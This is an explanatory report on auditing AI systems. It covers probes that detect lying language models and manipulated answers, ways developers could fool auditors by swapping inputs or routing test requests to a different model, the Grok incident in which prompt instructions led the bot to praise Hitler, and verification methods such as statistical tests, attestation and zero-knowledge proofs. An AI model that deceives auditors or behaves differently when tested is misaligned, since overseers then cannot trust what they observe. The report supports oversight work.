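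**Manipulated answers.** Here a dishonest developer receives one input but reports the model's answer to another. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that was as similar as possible to the original but got the opposite verdict from the model, with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

Probes given only the verdict scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the confidence score raised this by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The gain from the layer nearest the input makes sense because that layer keeps the most information about which input the model received. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

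In this experiment, the developer swapped the input but handed over the real activations from the swapped run. A developer more determined to cheat might also fabricate the activations. Goyal and colleagues point out that doing so is harder than flipping a verdict, and that catching it would take a capable probe and consistency checks across many samples.

**Lies.** The language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not this instruction. The table gives average AUCs, and the top left figure is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

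| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access varied by model. Probes that used only the reply text reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a model from Mistral, where full access added another 0.21.

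The high scores didn't carry over to other kinds of lie. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more conversations usually made this problem slightly worse. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognize when someone has told a model to lie. An auditor wouldn't know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

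The small size of the models limits the conclusion. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and passes them through layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, for a total of 865 parameters. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times that size. No auditor could build a probe that much larger than a language model with billions of parameters. The researchers also trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they already knew, whereas someone auditing a bank's lending model usually has only that model and doesn't know its true gap.

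The lie-detection task did use full-sized models, but it covered a single audit question with ready-made conversations. In all three tasks, activations were the deepest access available. No probe could fine-tune a model or read its training data, and Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data to future work. The results are good evidence that the right mix of resources depends on the audit claim, but weak evidence about how many queries a regulator should demand in exchange for, say, a frontier model's activations.

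### Can one kind of access replace another?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things auditors need: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of topics excluded from the training data | A minor update or a low-risk model |
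| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the share of the training data that could aid misuse | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | A release decision that depends on the results |

An auditor with a week can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less.

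Charnock and colleagues say that one aspect of access doesn't appear to substitute for another, whereas Goyal and colleagues find that it can. Charnock and colleagues argue, for instance, that a backdoor is very hard to find by querying a model, even for an auditor with the full dataset. They base their view on earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment, and they acknowledge that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline.

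The experiments support each side on different tasks. For detecting lies, 3,000 conversations without access to hidden layers were nearly as good as 100 with access to one (0.90 against 0.92), so an auditor could accept more queries in place of activations and lose little. For detecting manipulated answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the verdict. Training data are even harder to replace, because auditors use them to answer different questions, such as where a bias came from.

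### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to give each welfare recipient a fraud risk score. From 2018 it automatically put thousands of people with high scores under investigation, and hundreds lost their benefits. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* attributes these facts to an early investigation with the broadcaster VPRO. At that stage the journalists had the source code, the inputs and outputs, and technical documents. They could show that the score drew on details ranging from people's addresses to their mental health and hobbies.

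Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, call the training data, the model file and the code the "holy trinity of algorithmic accountability". Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to get them. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, and only after a year of negotiations, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). The city released the training data by accident, when officials sent the journalists some histograms without realising that the charts' source code contained the data.

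The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, according to *rotterdam risk scores*. Each tree is a small flowchart of questions about a person. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model combines their results into a score. With the model file, the journalists could rebuild the system, alter one detail about a person and see how the score changed. Their WIRED story reports that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score, and concludes that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

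The Pulitzer Center credits the code, the model and the training data together for the proof of discrimination, but each contributes something different:

| Part | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code and documents | Which personal details the system uses and what a high score leads to | How far each detail moves the score |
| Model file | The score of any person, real or invented | How many real people have such details |
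| Training data | What the model learned from, and realistic people to test it on | What investigators did to those they visited |

Suppose the city investigates everyone who scores above 0.70, and that poor Dutch adds 0.06 to a score. An auditor can work out from the model file that poor Dutch pushes people who would otherwise score between 0.64 and 0.70 above the threshold, but not how many such people there are, because that depends on the population. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) note that the journalists could test the model on anonymised data about Rotterdam's inhabitants, which made their tests realistic. The people in the training data might still differ from those the city was scoring at the time of the audit.

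None of the three parts could show how the investigations affected people, so the journalists spent months interviewing residents. One important finding did not require even the model file. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Nobody could have learned this by querying the model, because it was a fact about the city's conduct.

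France's social security agency, CNAF, similarly confirmed to the journalists that it had never audited its own model for bias. CNAF therefore had no such audit to support a claim of fairness, but that doesn't show its model was unfair. In 2021, before the journalists published their findings, official auditors in Rotterdam warned that some of the data could produce biased results, and the city paused the system. The auditors had identified only a risk, but the journalists' access let them measure an actual effect.

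### Searching training data without releasing them

Few organisations would deliberately publish records like Rotterdam's, and AI developers also want to protect their trade secrets. A possible compromise is to let auditors query the data. Casper and colleagues mention one such proposal, in which an auditor develops tests on an imitation of the model and data, and the developer runs them on the real ones.

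EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried this with OpenMined, which makes software for studying private data. EleutherAI hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents and played the part of the developer. The procedure had six steps:

1. The auditor receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
2. The auditor writes a program to answer the audit question.
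3. The auditor tests the program on the mock data.
4. The developer reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
5. The developer's machines run the approved program on the real data.
6. The developer inspects the results and releases them to the auditor.

The audit question was whether the training data contained information about three biological agents. All three were relatively harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones. The auditor's program ranked documents by a standard measure called TF-IDF, which in its simplest form is

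score of a word in a document = (times the word appears in it) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

A document scores highly if it often uses a word that is rare elsewhere. EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, so it could check the search. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

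| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

For RSV, the search returned about 60 documents (0.03% of 200,000), of which about 7 were relevant, and it missed about 4 other relevant ones. That is enough to show that the data contained material on RSV, which was all the auditor had asked. It would not be enough to verify the claim "We removed everything about this virus", because a search that misses four in ten relevant documents could easily return nothing when a few remain. EleutherAI suggests that searching by meaning instead of keyword would help.

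In a real audit, nobody would have a list of the relevant documents, so the auditor would have to measure the search's accuracy beforehand on other data. The training set would also be much larger, with trillions of words instead of 200,000 documents. But searching for one exact text could still be useful, for example to a novelist who wants to know whether a book was in the training data. The search would give a far more direct answer than membership tests on a model's weights can.

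The auditor in this demonstration saw only a summary of the results, never the documents, and had to trust that EleutherAI had run the approved program on the real training data. EleutherAI lists this as an unsolved problem. A developer could publish a hash of its dataset before the audit, which would stop it from swapping in a cleaned copy after reading the auditor's program. The hash would not prove that the developer had trained the model on that dataset.

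## How do unpublished settings change what a published model does?

An auditor can't tell from a model's weights and all its training data how a particular company runs the model. Two services can load identical weights and behave quite differently because their settings differ.

### What each setting does

- The system prompt is the easiest setting to change. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to xAI's chatbot Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had written at different times. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025).
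- The chat template turns a conversation into one continuous text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 made 218 valid tool calls (requests to use an outside program) when an engineer ran it with a faulty template set-up. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 on the same test.
- Sampling settings govern how the serving code picks the next token. The main one is the temperature, T. If two tokens have scores zᵢ and zⱼ, the odds of picking the first over the second are e^((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). A token that scores 2 points higher is about 7 times as likely as its rival at temperature 1, and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. Moonshot traced a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for its K2 Thinking model to misused sampling settings, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, but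 it doesn't say how far they moved the scores.
- Number precision is how many bits the host uses for each weight and each calculation. Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16 saves three-quarters of the memory but leaves only 16 possible levels. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which set language models a graduate economics exam, notes that several hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter run open-weight models at reduced precision to save money. Moonshot checks hosts with a long mathematics test because short benchmarks can hide the damage.
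- Filters block or restrict what goes in and out. Moonshot's service has one called the Enforcer, which stops Kimi K2 from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. In the vLLM test, which lacked it, 318 of 1,325 tool calls were invalid even after repairs to the template. Moonshot's service had no invalid calls, though the Enforcer may not explain the whole difference.
- Tools let the model fetch information or take actions. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said and aligned its answer with that, according to an explanation from xAI quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. Without a search tool, the same weights could not have looked this up.
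- Routing determines which model or host answers a request. OpenRouter passes requests to competing hosts, so *Wrong and More Confident* logged which one had answered each exam question. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, describes a service sold as Llama 4 Maverick whose answers pointed to another developer's model.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after someone changed the prompt of its reply bot on X without permission. The bot answers people who tag it in a post. According to Neowin, the change had bypassed xAI's review process, and xAI responded by tightening the process and putting the prompts on GitHub.

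Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a public instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another new instruction told it to assume that some information from the media is biased (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

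Anyone who had read the published prompts would naturally have suspected the line about politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed other text. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes its explanation, which comes down to three steps:

1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot.
2. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using.
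3. For the next 16 hours, these made the bot susceptible to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones.

xAI said it had found the responsible lines through experiments, including ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Willison reproduces the three lines it identified. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

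| Possible influence on the bot | Could a reader of the published prompts have seen it? |
|---|---|
| The instruction about politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| The old instruction about offending people | No, it was missing from the published history |
| The code that brought back the old instructions | No, the repository holds prompts and not the bot's code |
| The user posts that the bot took in | No, although many were public on X |

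The second row is based on *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, in which Willison looked for the line about offending people in the prompts that xAI had published. An outsider could add the three lines to a prompt and see how Grok responds, but would have to take xAI's word that its code had inserted them on 7 July.

xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that nobody had changed the weights. But a model with different training might have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions, so an auditor could reasonably test how easily a model's instructions can push it into such behaviour.

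Publication worked better a week later, when xAI announced that Grok 4 had searched the web after being asked for its surname and had picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The company changed the prompt and published the change on GitHub, where Willison found a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Readers could compare the old and new instructions, although they still had to trust that xAI was using the new ones.

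Asking a model for its prompt is a poor way to check what the prompt is. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison later added that the apparent refusal might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user extracted might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

xAI's published prompts may well be out of date. Willison noted in July 2025 that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged it to automate the updates. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text. But at the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the last change as six months earlier. Either xAI had not changed a prompt in half a year or the public copies were out of date. xAI may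 have updated them since, but an auditor should still check the date of the last change before relying on them.

The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the frontier systems of three other large developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps and has promised to log changes. The log can be precise enough to date a single passage. For example, Willison records that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added text to two models' prompts about how Claude may respond to rude users. However, the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and the updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through its API.

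### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

A public test result can also come from a different version than the one people download. When Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version, customised to appeal to human voters, and released a different one. Its announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score was for the downloadable version.

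LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons to show what voters preferred, and updated its rules to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. It also added the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

The two versions presumably had different weights, so matching the settings would not have made them perform equally well. People outside Meta and LMArena could have tested the downloadable model and found that it performed worse, but they could not examine the version that had earned the score.

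### Hosts of the same Kimi model

Many companies sell access to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts and that customers have no easy way to check. Moonshot responded with a public test of tool calls.

The test sends the same conversations to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. One measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls that have the correct format. The other, trigger similarity, measures whether the host calls tools at the same points as Moonshot does. It uses the F1 score:

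F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the repaired vLLM set-up, 82% of tool calls came where Moonshot's service also made one (precision), and the set-up matched 85% of Moonshot's tool calls (recall). Its F1 was about 84%.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports schema accuracy ranging from about 72% to 100%. Trigger similarity was 69.52% for the host Groq and 50.60% for Nebius. These figures look worse than they are, because even Moonshot's own services don't match each other perfectly. For K2 Thinking, Moonshot lists its faster Turbo service at 73% or more. If other Kimi models vary by a similar amount, Groq's result is close to normal variation, but Nebius's is not.

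Two providers of the same model can both score perfectly on one measure and still differ on another. In the K2 Thinking test of November 2025, every tool call from the host Fireworks and from Moonshot had the correct format. But Fireworks made 1,703 calls, about 13% fewer than Moonshot's 1,958.

The vLLM report is the best evidence of why hosts differ, because it follows one failure to its causes. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models. The engineer found three problems:

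- vLLM ignored an option that adds the marker opening the model's turn. The text stopped after the user's message, so the model often carried on writing instead of answering or calling a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small piece of code, and the template copied that code into the prompt.
- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly wrong format, and vLLM then discarded the whole call.

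Changing the template and its configuration, without retraining the model, fixed the first two problems and raised the number of valid tool calls from 218 to about 1,000 (the report's table gives 1,007 and its text 971).

The third problem rarely affected Moonshot's customers, because its service rewrites the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. People who download the weights don't get this software or the Enforcer, so a host can follow the public instructions and still do worse than Moonshot. Moonshot also competes with the companies it grades and uses its own service as the standard, so its grades are better evidence that hosts differ than of who is at fault.

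Moonshot later released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6, covering sampling settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which a host or a funded auditor can afford but most customers cannot.

Some hosts make changes that tests of tool calls might miss. *Forty Questions* examined a host of Kimi K2.5 whose answers looked like those of the older Kimi K2. The host also charged for 19 more input tokens than the messages accounted for. The surplus fell to 1 when the testers supplied their own system prompt, which suggests that the host was adding a default prompt. The answers still looked like Kimi K2's, so the default prompt didn't cause the resemblance.

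More likely, the host had switched off the reasoning that K2.5 normally does before it answers. The host's answers had a median length of 3 tokens, while other hosts' versions of K2.5 reasoned every time. With reasoning off, three of those versions also looked like Kimi K2. The test could not rule out that the host was running Kimi K2 under the newer name, since either setup would give the same answers.

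### Why identical runs can differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the serving code always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But Horace He and colleagues got 80 different answers when they sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, as they report in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (*Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog, 2025). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers had one token and 8 had another, according to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*.

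The main cause of the variation is how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers and, as in training, that order affects how it rounds them. This usually changes the tokens' scores too little to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can put the other one first, and the model then continues from a different text. Willison quotes He and colleagues' conclusion that this explains the variation at nearly all services. Users can't prevent it, because they don't control how many other people are using the server.

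When He and colleagues fixed the order of the sums so that it no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, another serving program. In 50 trials with a small Qwen model, the normal version gave 3 or 4 different answers to one prompt as the batch size varied, and up to 18 in a harder test. The fixed version gave the same answer to a given prompt every time.

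LMSYS puts the average slowdown from this fix at 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. LMSYS's figure is the extra time, so a job that took 100 seconds takes about 134, and the server gets through about a quarter less work. The slowdown can also affect other users. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 required a repeatable answer, the output of the whole batch fell by 56%.

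Newer methods reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, then checks the answers that have to be repeatable and redoes them if necessary. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to controlled sizes and reports 15–324% more output than the original fix. Hatta suggests deciding, for each rule, which parts of a system must be repeatable and what trade-offs are acceptable. An auditor who runs a private copy can accept a slower model, but the operator of a busy commercial service may not.

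*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also tested different equipment, comparing 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the model always selecting the most likely token. Accuracy and answer length varied across the combinations, especially with a common 16-bit number format. Using 32 bits greatly reduced this variation but takes more memory. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic isn't enough if the software that schedules requests or stores earlier results gives the processor different inputs.

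This variation matters most for claims about rare behaviour. Suppose a model's refusal of a dangerous request depends on a near-tie like the one at the 103rd token, and the model complies in 8 of 1,000 runs. An auditor who sends the request once will almost certainly see a refusal, and one who sends it 100 times still has about a 45% chance of seeing only refusals (0.992¹⁰⁰). Auditors who report that a model refused should therefore also report how many times they sent the request.

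### What an audit report has to record

For someone else to repeat a result, the report needs to include:

- the hashes of the weights, the chat template and the tokenizer files, which convert text to tokens (the Kimi repairs changed how the model behaved without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights alone would have missed them)
- the full system prompt, including any default text from the host and the descriptions of tools
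- the temperature, other sampling settings, random seed, maximum answer length and whether reasoning was on
- the precision of the stored weights and of the calculations
- the serving software and its version, any setting that makes answers repeatable, and the type and number of processors
- all filters, and any code that rewrites messages before the model reads them
- the tools on offer and what they returned, since a web search may give different results the next day
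- the host and model that answered each request, with the date and time
- the number of runs for each prompt and how much the answers varied.

An auditor who runs downloaded weights can record every setting used in the test. An auditor testing a commercial service usually has to mark several settings as unknown and limit the finding to that service on the dates of the test.

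## How can an outsider tell whether the running system is the one that was examined?

Even if an auditor records the hash of every file used in a test, the company can still run something else for its customers. This may be an accident, such as a faulty chat template, or a way to save money by using a smaller or less precise model. A company that recognises an auditor's account or a well-known set of test questions can also send those requests to the full model and other people's to a cheaper one. Musk promised to rule out such mismatches for one system when he said he would let third parties check X's servers against its public code.

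Outsiders can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, obtain signed evidence from the hardware of what it has loaded, or require a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but needs more cooperation from the company.

### Comparing answers statistically

An auditor who has a model's weights can run a trusted copy and check whether a commercial host's answers look as if they come from the same model. Matching single answers won't work, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole collections of answers instead:

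1. They chose a set of prompts. The main set had 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. They collected an average of 10 continuations per prompt from the trusted copy and 10 from the host, or about 250 from each.
3. They paired up continuations of the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token (or the same character, for hosts that return only text).
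4. They combined these counts into a distance between the two collections.
5. They worked out how large the distance could get by chance, by repeatedly comparing two samples from the trusted copy. They rejected a match only if the host's distance was larger than nearly all of these.

Statisticians call the distance the maximum mean discrepancy. In this test it is

distance = average matches within the trusted copy's answers + average matches within the host's answers − 2 × average matches between the two

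Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the host match at 14, and a pair with one from each matches at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with a 5% rate of false alarms, the test caught altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (each is one model as sold by one host) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They were lenient, accepting a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version of Meta's Llama weights, but 11 of the 31 differed from both. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from Meta's weights as Llama 3 8B is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI, which Liang co-founded,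 passed every test, and the paper discloses this connection.

A failed test does not prove that a host's answers are worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy scores.

The test can miss small changes. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision than at detecting other alterations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results for smaller models at reduced precision, where the test's detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. With the customary 5% threshold, a rate near 5% is no better than flagging hosts at random. The same paper found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, so different serving software can also make an honest host fail.

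A host can also swap the model for only some requests. If it sends a share q of them to another model, the distance shrinks to q² times its value for a complete swap. If it diverts one request in five, the distance is 4% as large, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the swap.

The comparison is much more precise if the auditor knows the host's random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that most modern serving software picks a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. These numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the seed, the weights and the full prompt can recompute every choice. Suppose "Paris" scores 5.0 and "Lyon" scores 4.0, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 1.5 to the second. "Lyon" should win by 0.3. If the host reports "Paris", the auditor records a discrepancy of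 0.3. Rounding can reverse a near-tie, but it is unlikely to explain many gaps of that size.

In the experiments, provider and auditor agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and 300 tokens of output were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. In one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect when the honest hosts used different processors, because the differences among those hosts partly hid the change. An auditor without the seed can send requests at temperature zero, where the choice of tokens doesn't depend on random numbers.

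None of these tests covers requests that the auditor didn't send. Fragments of Wikipedia are easy for a host to recognise, so an auditor should use ordinary accounts and prompts taken from normal work. The tests also require something to compare with, and for a closed model outsiders have only its earlier answers. These can show that the model has changed, but not which model is running now.

### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

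With attestation, the evidence comes from the machine that gives the answers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone, shows how this can work for a large public service. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software. The process has five steps:

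1. Apple publishes the software image of every production version and enters its measurements, which are hashes of the code, in a public log. The log is append-only, so Apple can't quietly remove or rewrite an entry.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software that it loads and signs the result.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the signature and looks for the same measurements in the log.
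4. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. If it doesn't, it refuses to send anything.
5. Researchers can download any listed image, check its hash against the log and examine it.

This makes it hard for Apple to show auditors one version and run another. Phones would not use a version that Apple left off the log, and researchers could download any version it listed. They would still have to notice what was wrong with it, which took two years for the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL.

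Most of the Private Cloud Compute software is harder to read than OpenSSL was, because Apple has released the source code of only some components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists four: the code that creates and checks attestations, the code on the user's device that enforces them, a filter that limits what the server's logs can contain, and the research tools. All four are covered by a limited-use licence. Researchers get the other components as binaries, which they cannot rebuild from source.

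Outsiders can run Apple's server software on a Mac, in a virtual research environment that the company supplies with demonstration models. This lets them study how a server handles a user's data, but, as with X's small demonstration model, it doesn't show what the production model would answer.

Apple gave third-party auditors and selected researchers early access to these tools before opening them to everyone, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used the environment to find a flaw that compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. This is good evidence that outsiders can examine the system properly. But a phone checking the log would have accepted the flawed software, because it was a genuine Apple release.

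The accounting firm EY examined another part of PCC, Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, and concluded in its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and did not examine physical security at the outside companies that house some of the servers. It wrote the report for Apple and a few named groups, and says no one else may rely on it.

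In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend PCC to Google's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Users must then also trust hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, and for components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Apple promised to publish the binaries for this extension too, and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Google's own comparable service, Private AI Compute, started with fewer of these protections. An external auditor reviewed the design of its first release, and Google promised further attestation later.

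Researchers keep finding ways to break protected hardware, so an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chips behind it.

Apple built this system for privacy, but a developer could list the hashes of its weights, serving code, system prompt and filters in the same way. If xAI had done so, and X's app had refused unlisted versions, the July 2025 update that revived Grok's old instructions would have needed a new log entry before the bot could post. Outsiders would have seen that something had changed, but they could have identified the change only if xAI had also published the files.

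### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It has three stages:

- **Commitment.** The developer computes a short value from the weights and publishes it. The value reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later find different weights that fit it.
- **Proof.** For a given prompt and answer, the developer's computers produce a proof that weights matching the commitment, run through the agreed calculations, give that answer.
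- **Verification.** Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer without having the weights.

If the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Verification can be quick because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns. An auditor can pick a random list of n numbers, r, and test whether

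A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying two n × n matrices, A and B, in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while this test takes about 3n². When n is 4,000, that is 64 billion multiplications compared with 48 million. If C is not the product of A and B, it will almost always fail the test. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related random checks to committed numbers, so the auditor never sees the matrices.

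Producing the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues note that in 2022, proving one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. The table gives later figures from Karvonen and colleagues, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Sable* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Time to produce a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
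| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds, plus 2.4 to verify | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens | Calculated from rates in *Sable* |

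The times don't rise steadily with model size because the methods and hardware differ. The GPT-2 figures were measured on ordinary processors, while the 13B and 32B figures were measured on graphics processors. The task in the last row is also easier, because *Sable* does not yet hide the weights.

Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B would take about 18 days. This looks far too high, because it assumes that every token needs its own 803-second proof. *Sable* reports that the same proof system takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, a single 803-second proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would cover about 2,000 tokens. A developer could wait until an answer was complete and prove all of it together, in minutes instead of days.

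Even minutes are a long time for a service that answers in seconds, and the faster schemes have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that takes milliseconds, but it rests on weaker assumptions and its proofs include some of the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so several machines can share the work and an auditor can check the most important layers first. Full assurance still requires checking every layer, because a developer could have altered any layer the auditor skipped.

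Most proof systems also have trouble with rounding, because they prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while real services use floating-point numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, the two versions may choose differently, and an honest company then can't prove the answer it gave. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the service's real calculations instead, allowing for a small rounding error in each. The commitment covers hidden system prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights, so the proof would also detect a change of settings.

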